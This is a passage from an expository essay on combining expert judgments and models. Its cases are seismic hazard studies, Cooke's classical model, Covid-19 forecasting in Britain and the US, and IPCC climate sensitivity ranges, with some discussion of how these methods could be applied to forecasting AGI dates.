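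The two studies ranked the sites by hazard in about the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher. A review panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, describes gaps of orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. According to the Department of Energy (1992), Livermore's mean was generally above its 85th percentile, so a small share of very high estimates was raising the mean.

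### How much one expert explains

Many of those high estimates came from Livermore's ground-motion expert 5. The expert's model combined Californian data on how strongly people feel a given amount of shaking with eastern data on how felt intensity falls with distance. Consultants told the Department of Energy that the Californian relationship might not hold in the east and that the combination gave biased results. They recommended deleting the model. One version of the Department's guidelines had kept it because it made the results conservative. A reviewer objected that including it raised the guidelines' approximate mean acceleration by 25% to 40%. The Department settled on the median curves from both studies, excluding expert 5.

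But expert 5 was only part of the problem. In 1992 and 1993, Livermore interviewed its experts, having used questionnaires the first time. Sobel reports that the mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The new answers about how often earthquakes happen, which had nothing to do with expert 5, alone cut it by a factor of five. The new ground-motion answers cut it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. At sites where that factor was 1, the old ground-motion models cannot have caused the higher estimates.

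The questionnaire had asked about earthquake frequency in an unhelpful way. Seismologists describe it with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude m. Livermore had asked for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each. A small change in b has a huge effect at high magnitudes. In an invented region where a is 3 and b is 0.9, a magnitude 7 earthquake happens about once in 2,000 years. If b is 0.7, it happens about once in 80 years. An expert who thought 0.7 just possible may not have realised what this implied. In the interviews, Livermore asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes. The experts' best estimates hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank at every magnitude, and the mean fell with it.

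After Livermore corrected its questions, its mean estimates differed from EPRI's only by small factors. Most of the apparent scientific disagreement had come from how Livermore had questioned its experts.

### Which average a regulator should use

Suppose four experts estimate that a site has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous earthquake each year, and a fifth gives a different figure.

| Summary | Fifth expert says 1 in 1,000 | Fifth says 1 in 100 | Fifth says 1 in 10 million |
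|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the first column, the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of the mean. An estimate that is far too high therefore dominates the mean, while one that is too low by the same factor barely affects it.

The mean can still be right. If the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct, there is a 20% chance that the hazard is 1 in 1,000, and the overall probability of a dangerous earthquake next year is 1 in 4,800. Across 100 such plants running for 40 years, the mean implies 0.8 dangerous earthquakes and the median 0.04. A regulator who used the median would ignore the 20% chance that the hazard is a hundred times higher than most experts think. The geometric mean fairly describes a typical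 opinion, but it doesn't give the expected number of dangerous earthquakes either.

The mean depends on the weights, though, and one-fifth may be far too much for the fifth expert. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, recall an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would occur throughout the north-western United States. Such an expert makes up one-fifth of a panel of five, but may agree that fewer than one in a hundred other specialists would say the same. Giving the fifth expert a weight of 1/100 lowers the mean in the first column to about 1 in 50,000, which is still twice what the other four experts said.

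A lone expert can be right, so a regulator should not give an opinion less weight merely because it is unusual. Budnitz and colleagues reserve the term "outlier" for an expert who holds an unusual opinion and cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. A safety regulator should use the mean, because it reflects the expected harm, but only after examining the evidence behind the highest estimates. It should also publish the median and the mean without the outlier.

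One problem with medians is that they still move when most of the experts change their minds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a median of 1 in 100,000 a year as its reference hazard, and its *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* gives a later re-estimate of 6 to 7 in 100,000.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members wrote the 1997 report. The committee's first task was to reconcile the two studies. When Livermore traced the gap to the questions it had asked its experts, the committee turned to designing a better procedure. It concluded that differences between studies came mainly from how people ran them, not from the earth science.

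The committee defined four levels of study, so that minor questions would not need a full panel.

| Level | Who weighs the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the published models and decides how much weight each deserves |
| 2 | The integrator also consults the scientists who proposed the models |
| 3 | The integrator brings those scientists together to debate |
| 4 | A facilitator convenes a formal panel, and each member weighs all the models |

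The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) treats Level 3 and Level 4 studies as equally trustworthy. Costs rise most from Level 2 to Level 3.

At every level, the process separates proponents from evaluators. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator weighs all the models, including their own. One person can do both at different times, but everyone must know which role that person is in. Without this rule, a member of a five-person panel who believes only in their own model gives it a fifth of the weight, even if nobody else accepts it.

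In the 1997 version, Level 4 panel members first give their own judgement of the evidence, then say what distribution would represent the whole informed scientific community. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things the panel might agree on: one value, one probability distribution that each member personally believes, a distribution that represents the panel, or a distribution that represents the community. They aim for agreement on the community distribution, which scientists can accept while still disagreeing about earthquakes.

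Level 3 and 4 studies hold three workshops. At the first, participants identify the important questions and the available data. At the second, proponents defend their models. At the third, evaluators present draft models and see how each choice affects the hazard. Independent reviewers follow the project throughout and must state their conclusions in a closing letter. The organisers also try to prevent anchoring, which means staying too close to a number one has already seen. In early workshops they can rescale the hazard curves so that evaluators see which assumptions matter without learning whether the site looks safe.

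The result should represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. An interpretation needs a sound technical argument, however many people hold it. The 2018 guidance is stricter than the 1997 report about interpretations that lack one, and tells evaluators to leave them out instead of including them at a low weight for completeness. Even a low weight can matter, since a weight of 1% was enough to double the mean in the worked example.

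The guidance also warns of the opposite mistake, because experts tend to underestimate their uncertainty and published models may not cover every possibility. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured the right range, so confidence has to come from the procedure and the reviewers' approval. The National Research Council likewise thought that quality depends on choosing experts wisely and leading their discussions skilfully. Relying on procedure is a serious weakness, because if two well-run panels disagreed, the procedure could not show which was right.

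### Switzerland's PEGASOS study

Switzerland required a study for all its nuclear plants at Level 4, the most demanding level of the SSHAC process. The plants' association, swissnuclear, sponsored the study, PEGASOS, which ran from 2001 to 2004. The Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate, ENSI, calls its assessment "mainly positive" in *PEGASOS*. It used the results to order safety improvements, but suggested refinements that might reduce the substantial spread in the hazard estimates.

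The purpose was to represent what scientists could defend, so a wide spread is not in itself a fault. Better data can narrow it, however, and the operators paid for a second project to collect some. According to swissnuclear (2024), the PEGASOS Refinement Project ran from 2008 to 2013 with 25 key experts from the United States and eight European countries. The operators again chose Level 4, partly so that the results would last and the regulator would accept them.

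The inspectorate's review team rejected the study's final hazard figures as unsuitable for safety decisions at Swiss plants. A reply from swissnuclear (2015) lists the team's six criticisms, all about the part of the study that described where earthquakes start and how large and frequent they are. The team criticised things such as the experts' estimates of maximum magnitude and the earthquake catalogue they had used.

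In its reply, swissnuclear pointed out that reviewers in a Level 4 study are supposed to follow the work as it happens. Klügel (2016), a risk analyst at one of the plants, confirms in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* that the inspectorate had done so from the beginning. Continuous review is meant to raise fundamental objections while the experts can still respond, but here it failed to settle them. The operators had an obvious interest in avoiding expensive upgrades, but Klügel stresses that the scientists worked independently of them.

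ENSI acknowledged that the project had improved on earlier methods, but in 2016 it set the official hazard using its own "hybrid model". The plants then had until September 2020 to finish proving that they were safe under the new figures. Nearly two decades passed between the start of PEGASOS and that deadline, including eight or nine years of expert study. Budnitz and colleagues had hoped that a properly run study would remain stable for five to ten years, but the refinement project's figures lasted less than three. According to the 2018 guidance, even a study that follows every rule may not win a regulator's approval.

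### Weighting experts by their test results

Roger Cooke's classical model replaces much of this judgement with a test. Experts answer the real questions along with "seed" questions, whose answers only the organisers know. For each quantity, experts give three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

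The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is

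I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that band i covers. The analyst averages I over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or is zero if C falls below a chosen cutoff, and the final forecast is a weighted linear pool.

Two invented experts answer 20 seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Both always give a median of 50.

| Expert | True answers in the four bands | C | Usual 90% range | I | C × I |
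|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 20 to 80 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 45 to 55 | 1.76 | 0.0002 |

The overconfident expert gives much more information but misses half the answers, so they get less than a five-hundredth of the cautious expert's weight. Differences in calibration can easily outweigh differences in information. In simulations with eight experts, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that the version of the model with an optimised cutoff gave almost all the weight to one or two.

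There is a good case for testing experts. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Their earlier analysis of the same studies, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one. But that comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, which gives performance weighting, Cooke's method, an unfair advantage.

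Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test, cross-validation, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, Cooke's method beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Its forecasts were less well calibrated but about twice as informative, and it won because the overall score multiplies calibration by informativeness. A safety regulator might reasonably prefer equal weighting, since false confidence about a nuclear plant is worse than a wide range.

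*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes a similar objection to an older comparison. Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but the comparison used the same scoring formula that the method uses to choose its weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites other studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. The evidence favours Cooke's method if the user wants narrower forecasts and has good seed questions, but the advantage is smaller than early results suggested.

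### What either method would need for AGI dates

A SSHAC study of AGI would need an agreed definition, such as the LEAP panel's, and would have to divide the forecast into parts to examine separately. Earthquake experts estimate where earthquakes start, how often they occur and how shaking travels. Evaluators of AGI forecasts could separately consider the growth of computing power, how far today's methods can go, and how much AI speeds up its own development. People such as Kokotajlo and Erdil could act as proponents, and evaluators with no stake in a company or a published forecast could decide how much weight each argument deserves.

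Livermore's experience suggests that such a study should begin by testing its questions. The 69-year gap between two wordings in the AI Impacts survey is at least as suspicious as the gap between Livermore and EPRI, and a panel could ask the same people both questions and have them explain any difference. Unlike the seismologists of the 1990s, AI researchers have surveys of thousands of people, which can show whether one expert in five or one in a hundred holds an unusual view. A facilitator would not have to guess how common the view is, though its popularity would not show that it was correct.

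The main obstacle for an AGI panel would be speed, because forecasters such as Kokotajlo change their dates by years within months, which would make a five-year study useless. The 2018 guidance allows a small Level 1 study to check whether new evidence calls for a larger revision, and an AGI panel would need to run one several times a year.

Cooke's method would need perhaps twenty seed questions, and test scores, computing costs and AI companies' revenue are obvious topics for them. It would be harder to ensure that skill on these questions predicts skill at forecasting when AGI will arrive. Researchers could partly check this by seeing whether the people who forecast AI best one year ahead also do best three or five years ahead.

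The seed questions would also have to be reasonably independent. If AI progresses unusually fast for a year, almost every test score will be higher than expected, and twenty questions will provide little more evidence than a few. In the 2026 simulations, when the answers to seed questions were related, the standard score fell below 0.05 for about a quarter of the well-calibrated experts with broad, uninformative ranges, rather than the expected one in twenty or so. A correction reduced the share to 9%. Without the correction, a panel on AGI could give nearly all the weight to one or two people who happened to expect a fast year.

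## Covid-19 in Britain and the United States: combined models and worst cases

Epidemiologists who advised governments on Covid-19 found out within weeks whether many of their forecasts were right, unlike forecasters of earthquakes or AGI. American researchers used these results to test whether combining models works. British advisers combined models too, but nobody could check their best-known number. The British government also defended a lockdown with a scenario that many people mistook for a forecast.

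### How Britain combined estimates of R

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Modellers cannot observe R directly, so they infer it from test results, hospital admissions or deaths. In Britain this was the job of SPI-M-O, a committee of modellers that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the main source of scientific advice to ministers.

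Manley, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, describe how SPI-M-O and a government modelling team produced one range for England each week in 2021:

1. Each modelling group submitted five points on its probability distribution for R, the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.
2. Analysts took the median as the model's central estimate and worked out a standard deviation from the percentiles, with a correction for very lopsided distributions.
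3. They combined the models statistically, giving each the same weight.
4. The modellers met to explain their results and agree on a consensus. They could exclude a model only for a clear error or for behaviour that made no epidemiological sense.
5. A review group of modellers and officials approved the range, and the government published it to one decimal place, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up.

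The third step used a random-effects model, which can be written as

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the central estimate of model i, μ is the value all the models estimate, uᵢ is the error from that model's assumptions, and eᵢ is the model's reported uncertainty. With equal weights, the estimate of μ is the simple average. The published range was a 90% confidence interval for μ. Like the narrow band in the AI Impacts chart, it showed uncertainty about the average rather than how far apart the models were.

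Suppose four models put R at 0.85, 0.90, 1.05 and 1.10, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. The average is 0.975 and the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.07, which the government would have published as 0.8 to 1.1. If sixteen models were divided equally among the same four values, the estimates would be just as spread out, but the interval would shrink to between 0.93 and 1.02 and contain none of the sixteen central estimates. Rounding the interval outwards to between 0.9 and 1.1 would make this problem harder to see but would not fix it.

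In September 2021, models that used case data estimated R at between 0.98 and 1.15, while models that used hospital data estimated it at between 0.80 and 0.93. The epidemic was probably growing according to the case data but shrinking according to the hospital data. Schools had just reopened, and hospital data can miss infections among young people, which may explain some of the gap. A minister who saw only the combined range would have learned that R was near 1, but not that the two kinds of data gave conflicting estimates.

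Manley and colleagues found that the range hardly changed when they gave equal weight to each kind of data, or to each kind of model, instead of to each model. They rejected the common method of giving more weight to models with less uncertainty, because those models are not necessarily more accurate. These are good reasons to think the method was stable, but they don't show that it was accurate. *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* points out that simple and detailed models could all be wrong in the same way, since there is no definitive measurement to compare them with.

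### What a reasonable worst case is

British officials also planned with a "reasonable worst case". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), defines this as the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, and stresses that it is not a prediction. In early 2020 the reasonable worst case was that up to 80% of the population would be infected.

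In practice, the definition was looser. SPI-M-O's *Planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020), written that July, compares three models of the coming winter, all of which included some countermeasures. The committee chose Imperial College London's model because it showed the measures failing to control the second wave. Choosing the most pessimistic model makes sense for planning hospital capacity, since having too few beds is worse than having too many. But the result is misleading when people don't know how the committee chose the model.

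| Type of statement | Question it answers | What would show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How many people will die next week? | Next week's deaths, over many such forecasts |
| Scenario | How many would die if policy stayed the same? | Deaths, but only if policy does stay the same |
| Reasonable worst case | How bad could it realistically get? | A worse outcome under the same assumptions, but not a milder one |

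The Academy of Medical Sciences had published its own worst case for that winter. In the copy released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), R rises to 1.7 from September 2020 and deaths peak in January or February. SPI-M's *SPI M preparatory analysis long term scenarios* (2020) puts the resulting hospital deaths at almost 120,000 by June 2021, and uses this example to explain that projections over such long periods are useful only as scenarios.

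### The slide of 31 October 2020

SPI-M's paper is dated the day that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, held a press conference to announce a second lockdown for England. A slide shown there gave four scenarios for daily deaths, the highest of which reached about 4,000. SPI-M says the scenarios showed how the epidemic of early October would develop if policy did not change. It summarises them as a large epidemic with about 2,000 deaths a day and a peak in December. The 4,000 figure, which caused the argument, was the peak of the highest scenario and about twice the figure in SPI-M's own summary. Hallett describes the scenarios as drafts of a reasonable worst case.

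They were also several weeks old. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020), the Labour peer Lord Rooker complained that the presenters had given no sources and that the information's early October date appeared only in the small print. Another peer, quoted by Parallel Parliament (2020), said the government should never have shown the graph, since 4,000 deaths a day was more than Brazil, with three times the population, had suffered.

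England was then recording about 200 deaths a day. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered in England* (2020), the microbiologist Simon Clarke said the outdated projections had "muddied the waters". He recalled that people had criticised Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, for warning in September that deaths could reach 200 a day by mid-November. Deaths reached that level about two weeks early. Whitty's warning had proved too mild, but the government weakened its case by showing a long-range scenario that looked absurd.

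According to Hallett, newspapers and some politicians treated the scenarios as predictions and attacked the modellers when deaths stayed far lower. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College told the Inquiry that critics had portrayed modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers". The attacks were unfair, because the scenarios assumed no change in policy and the lockdown began five days after the press conference. Nobody can know how many people would have died without it. Critics had a better case when they objected to the age of the data, since anyone could compare the start of each curve with deaths that had already happened. The Spectator handled such material better. When it published the confidential worst case from July in *Covid in winter 2020, a worst-case scenario*, it told readers that this was an example of how bad things might get and not a prediction.

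On 5 November the statistics regulator urged all the UK's governments to present Covid data more transparently and clearly, but it did not rule on whether 4,000 was a reasonable figure (UK Statistics Authority, *Office for Statistics Regulation calls for UK governments to provide more transparency*). Its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to MPs that data ministers use in public should be available to everyone, with its context and sources explained. Lord Bethell, answering for the government in the Lords, said the regulator's concern was about the use of material in press conferences and not about the statistics themselves. That is true but a weak defence, because a correctly calculated curve can still mislead viewers who don't know what it assumes or when it was made.

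The UK government's *Coronavirus press conferences quality and methodology information report* describes rules that would have helped. Under these rules, slides include links to their sources and notes on their limitations, a senior analyst approves the slides before the broadcast, and the government usually publishes the data during the press conference.

### What the Inquiry concluded about consensus advice

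SAGE gave its advice as a consensus, written up in its minutes. This followed a 2010 review of the response to swine flu that recommended giving ministers a unified statement of the science. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE aimed to give a central view and to indicate the spread of opinion where necessary. However, the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was.

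In March 2020, SAGE's consensus that infections were doubling every five to six days was badly wrong. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* reports that confirmed cases were doubling about every three days, as its researchers told the modelling committee on 20 March. Over 15 days, an epidemic that doubles every five days grows eightfold, but one that doubles every three days grows 32-fold. Varied estimates had been available for weeks, but those from the best-established groups and journals had dominated the discussion. *Epidemic interventions* describes the same dispute as one between Imperial College, which used five days, and researchers at Manchester, who thought three was closer. Splitting the difference would not have helped much, since a doubling time of four days gives only 13-fold growth.

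Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that SAGE and its subgroups put too much emphasis on consensus. He thought that presenting one view would steer ministers towards a limited set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, argued the opposite. He said that a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe, and would then rely on one person instead of a group that had tested its ideas. Both seem right to me. Each warns against too simple a choice, and a consensus that also reports the main dissent would avoid that.

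Hallett came close to this position. She concluded that the consensus approach had been effective on balance, but recommended that future minutes state the group's level of confidence, make uncertainties clearer and explain their causes. She did not want advisers to record every differing opinion, because this would take too long in an emergency. Reaching a consensus already took up to two days. She considered this worthwhile, although cases that double every three days rise by almost 60% in two days.

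Hallett's harshest criticism was of how ministers used the advice. They failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios, even though SPI-M-O had written explanatory notes for them. She recommended a short course in modelling for ministers and officials at the start of any future emergency. Ministers also used some version of the phrase "following the science" at half of the 30 press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett objected that this made politicians' decisions look like scientists' decisions. It also implied that all scientists agreed, although SAGE had reached its consensus from several views.

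### The White House's "cubic fit"

The White House is a clearer case of selection. On 5 May 2020, its Council of Economic Advisers tweeted a chart of American Covid deaths with several projections, including a "cubic fit" that fell to zero by 15 May. Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) reports that Hassett had made it with a basic Excel function.

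Officials had better forecasts than Hassett's. According to a newspaper report quoted in emptywheel's *Live and let die the data manipulation begins* (2020), models shown at the White House in late March had put deaths at 100,000 to 240,000 in the best case. President Trump wanted data that would justify reopening the economy, and a small team under Hassett, who had no background in infectious diseases, built its own model. The National Memo's *Top Trump advisers model predicts deaths at zero by May 15* reports that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, expected 1,551 deaths on the day Hassett's curve reached zero. IHME had just raised its forecast of total deaths by early August to 134,475, almost double its previous figure, as Mediaite's *FLASHBACK* (2020) notes.

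A cubic is a curve of the form

y = a + bt + ct² + dt³

where t is time. Excel chooses the four constants that bring the curve closest to past data. Such a curve can follow the past well and still be useless for the future, because the t³ term soon outweighs the others. For example, y = 6t² − t³ gives 0, 5, 16, 27, 32 and 25 deaths in weeks 0 to 5. It then gives zero in week 6 and minus 49 in week 7. Fitting the curve to the logarithm of deaths prevents negative numbers, but *How Not to Fit a Trend* (2020), a statistician's blog post, explains that this is still blind curve-fitting. Nothing in the formula represents infection, immunity or people's behaviour.

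The Council replied that it had fitted the curve to make the data easier to see. But the curve extended into the future, and Vice pointed out that the chart showed it next to real forecasts without any disclaimer. Jason Furman, who had chaired the Council under President Obama, accused it of choosing the formula to get the result it wanted. The chart alone can't prove that motive. If the report quoted in Mother Jones' *Lying With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020) is right, officials were using the curve, along with IHME's model, to make decisions about reopening.

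### How the Forecast Hub combined models

A month before that tweet, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Any team could submit forecasts, using any method. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that by May 2022 the Hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models.

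The Hub could combine so many models because it made every team answer the same questions in the same format. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for deaths. Each week, teams forecast the number of reported deaths in each state one, two, three and four weeks ahead. They gave 23 quantiles for each number. The lowest was the value they thought deaths had a 1% chance of falling below, and the highest was the value they thought deaths had a 99% chance of falling below. The Hub's ensemble took the median of all the models' values at each quantile.

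Cramer and colleagues judged the models by the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges but penalises those that miss. For one range from l to u, which should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome from the range)

The score for a range is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For a 50% range, the penalty is four times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. Suppose a model gives a 50% range of 40 to 60 deaths, and 30 people die. The width is 20 and the penalty is 4 × 10, so the score is 60. A wider range of 25 to 75 would have scored 50, with no penalty. The full score is a weighted average over ranges of several widths, and also counts the error of the median.

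The evaluators compared each model with a simple baseline forecast that next week's number would be the same as last week's. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) did the same for cases in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*.

| | Deaths (Cramer and colleagues) | Cases (Lopez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared, including the baseline | 28 | 26 |
| Period | April 2020 to October 2021 | July 2020 to December 2021 |
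| Horizon | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Models better than the baseline for states | 18 of 27 | 7 of 22 |
| Ensemble's rank | First | Second |

The ensemble's error in forecasting deaths was 39% lower than the baseline's. The best single model's error was 37% lower, but nobody could have known in advance which model that would be. The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in every state. It produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes, while those of IHME's model contained only 59%.

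### Where the ensemble failed

The ensemble did worst when the epidemic changed direction or speed. It tended to forecast too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In one week of December 2020, 15 of the 26 other models made better four-week forecasts. Most models made the same kind of error at these times, so taking the median did not remove it.

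Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, because a rise in cases warns of a rise in deaths, but no warning as clear came before a rise in cases. While cases were rising in three waves, including Delta and Omicron, the 95% ranges contained less than half of the outcomes. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because of these repeated failures. In the last set it posted, cases in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% range at every horizon.

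Even then, relying on a single model was usually no safer. The only one that beat the ensemble on cases was itself a combination of three models, with weights that its makers adjusted by hand each week. They stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows whether it would have done better than the ensemble in that wave. The ensemble still beat the baseline in every phase of the epidemic. Its main fault was that its ranges were too narrow, and users would have done better to widen them whenever cases were changing quickly.

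### Why Covid forecasters could test averaging

Cramer and colleagues could score each model against up to 17,006 outcomes. These were far from independent, since one wave could raise deaths in dozens of states at once, but they covered several waves and every state. The Hub could therefore improve its method as it went along. It began by averaging the models' quantiles and switched to medians after seven weeks. It also tried more complex combinations, which were slightly more accurate for deaths but less consistent. For cases, a version that gave more weight to models with good records did not beat the simple median. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) were also able to apply Cooke's method to 22 of the models, using real forecasts in place of specially written seed questions.

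Forecasts of when AGI will arrive cannot be tested this way, because it can arrive only once. Forecasters can build up a record on near-term AI questions, but the Covid results suggest caution about extending it to distant events. Four-week forecasts of deaths had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was about three to four times as large as at one week. Going from forecasting AI one year ahead to forecasting it around 2050 is a similar jump in relative terms. The combined Covid forecasts were also least reliable when the epidemic was speeding up, which gives particular reason for doubt if AI progress is speeding up.

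## Climate reports: calibrated ranges and scenarios without probabilities

Climate scientists cannot check their projections for 2100 within weeks, as Covid modellers could check theirs. Governments rely mainly on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published research. These reports treat the two largest unknowns differently. They give a range with a stated probability for the climate's response to carbon dioxide. For future carbon dioxide emissions, they use scenarios, which have mostly had no probabilities.

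### Forty years of the same range

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it in the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979). According to The Conversation, the panel concluded that the most probable figure was "near 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C", or a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

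Sousounis (2020), writing for a company that models catastrophe risks, reports that the IPCC adopted this range in 1990 and later defined it as "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. The range hardly changed for 40 years, although the IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 before returning it to 1.5 °C in 2013. Its meaning may have changed more, because in statistics a "probable error" traditionally marks a range with only a 50% chance of containing the true value. If Charney's panel used the term strictly, the IPCC was expressing more certainty with the same range.

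Decades of measurements did not settle the question, for reasons that a simple formula makes clear. Warming is roughly

T = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where S is the sensitivity, C₀ is the original concentration of carbon dioxide and C is the new one. In the 40 years after Charney's report, the concentration rose by about 21% and the temperature by about 0.66 °C. The logarithm of 1.21 to base 2 is 0.275, which makes S about 2.4 °C. But the oceans take centuries to warm fully, so more warming is still to come. Other greenhouse gases added to the warming, and air pollution hid some of it by reflecting sunlight. If pollution hid a lot, the sensitivity could be much higher than 2.4 °C. Recent warming is therefore better at ruling out low values than high ones.

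### How the 2021 report narrowed it

The IPCC's 2021 report estimates climate sensitivity by combining evidence from the physics of clouds and water vapour, warming since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past, and links between models' sensitivities and things scientists can observe. From recent warming and past climates, it derives limits on one side only, such as a value that the sensitivity very probably exceeds.

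Several pieces of weak evidence can be strong when combined. In this invented example, four values of climate sensitivity start out equally probable. The second and third columns show how well each value fits the evidence.

| Sensitivity | Fit with recent warming | Fit with past climates | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 °C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 63% |
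| 4.5 °C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 28% |
| 6 °C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 6% |

Evidence from recent warming alone would give 6 °C a probability of 27%, and evidence from past climates alone would give 1.5 °C a probability of 19%. Combining the two by multiplication makes both temperatures improbable. This is correct only if the two kinds of evidence have independent errors, which is also a condition for extremising a panel's forecasts. A large study in 2020 made a formal calculation of this kind and found only a very small chance of more than 5 °C, according to CleanTechnica's *The Best Case Climate Warming Scenario Is So Not Happening* (2020).

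The IPCC combined the evidence by judgement and reached similar conclusions. Its best estimate was 3 °C, the same as Charney's, but its likely range was 2.5 to 4 °C, half as wide as the range that had lasted for four decades. The IPCC was also virtually certain that climate sensitivity was above 1.5 °C, the lower end of the old range.

### When some models ran too hot

Climate models were a poor guide to the top of the sensitivity range. Some of the new models built for the 2021 IPCC report had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and several of these "hot" models also exaggerated the warming of recent decades. Earlier IPCC reports had based their projections largely on the average and spread of all the models. If the 2021 report had done the same, models that fitted the evidence badly would have raised its projections. Using the median would have limited the effect of a few hot models, but it would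 not have corrected an error shared by most of the models. Shared errors are possible because modelling groups borrow methods and computer code from each other.

The IPCC therefore did not use the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence for its range. To project future temperature, it combined the models' results with observed warming and the new estimate of sensitivity. This is closer to the earthquake experts' SSHAC process, in which evaluators weigh the support for each model, than to the Covid-19 Forecast Hub's median. The IPCC could do this because it had evidence about sensitivity from outside the models. After the report, other researchers could still download the models' results and average them all, which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned against in a 2022 article in Nature.

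### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses two scales to express uncertainty. The first is for likelihood, and the *Summary for Policymakers* defines each term on it as a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
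| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

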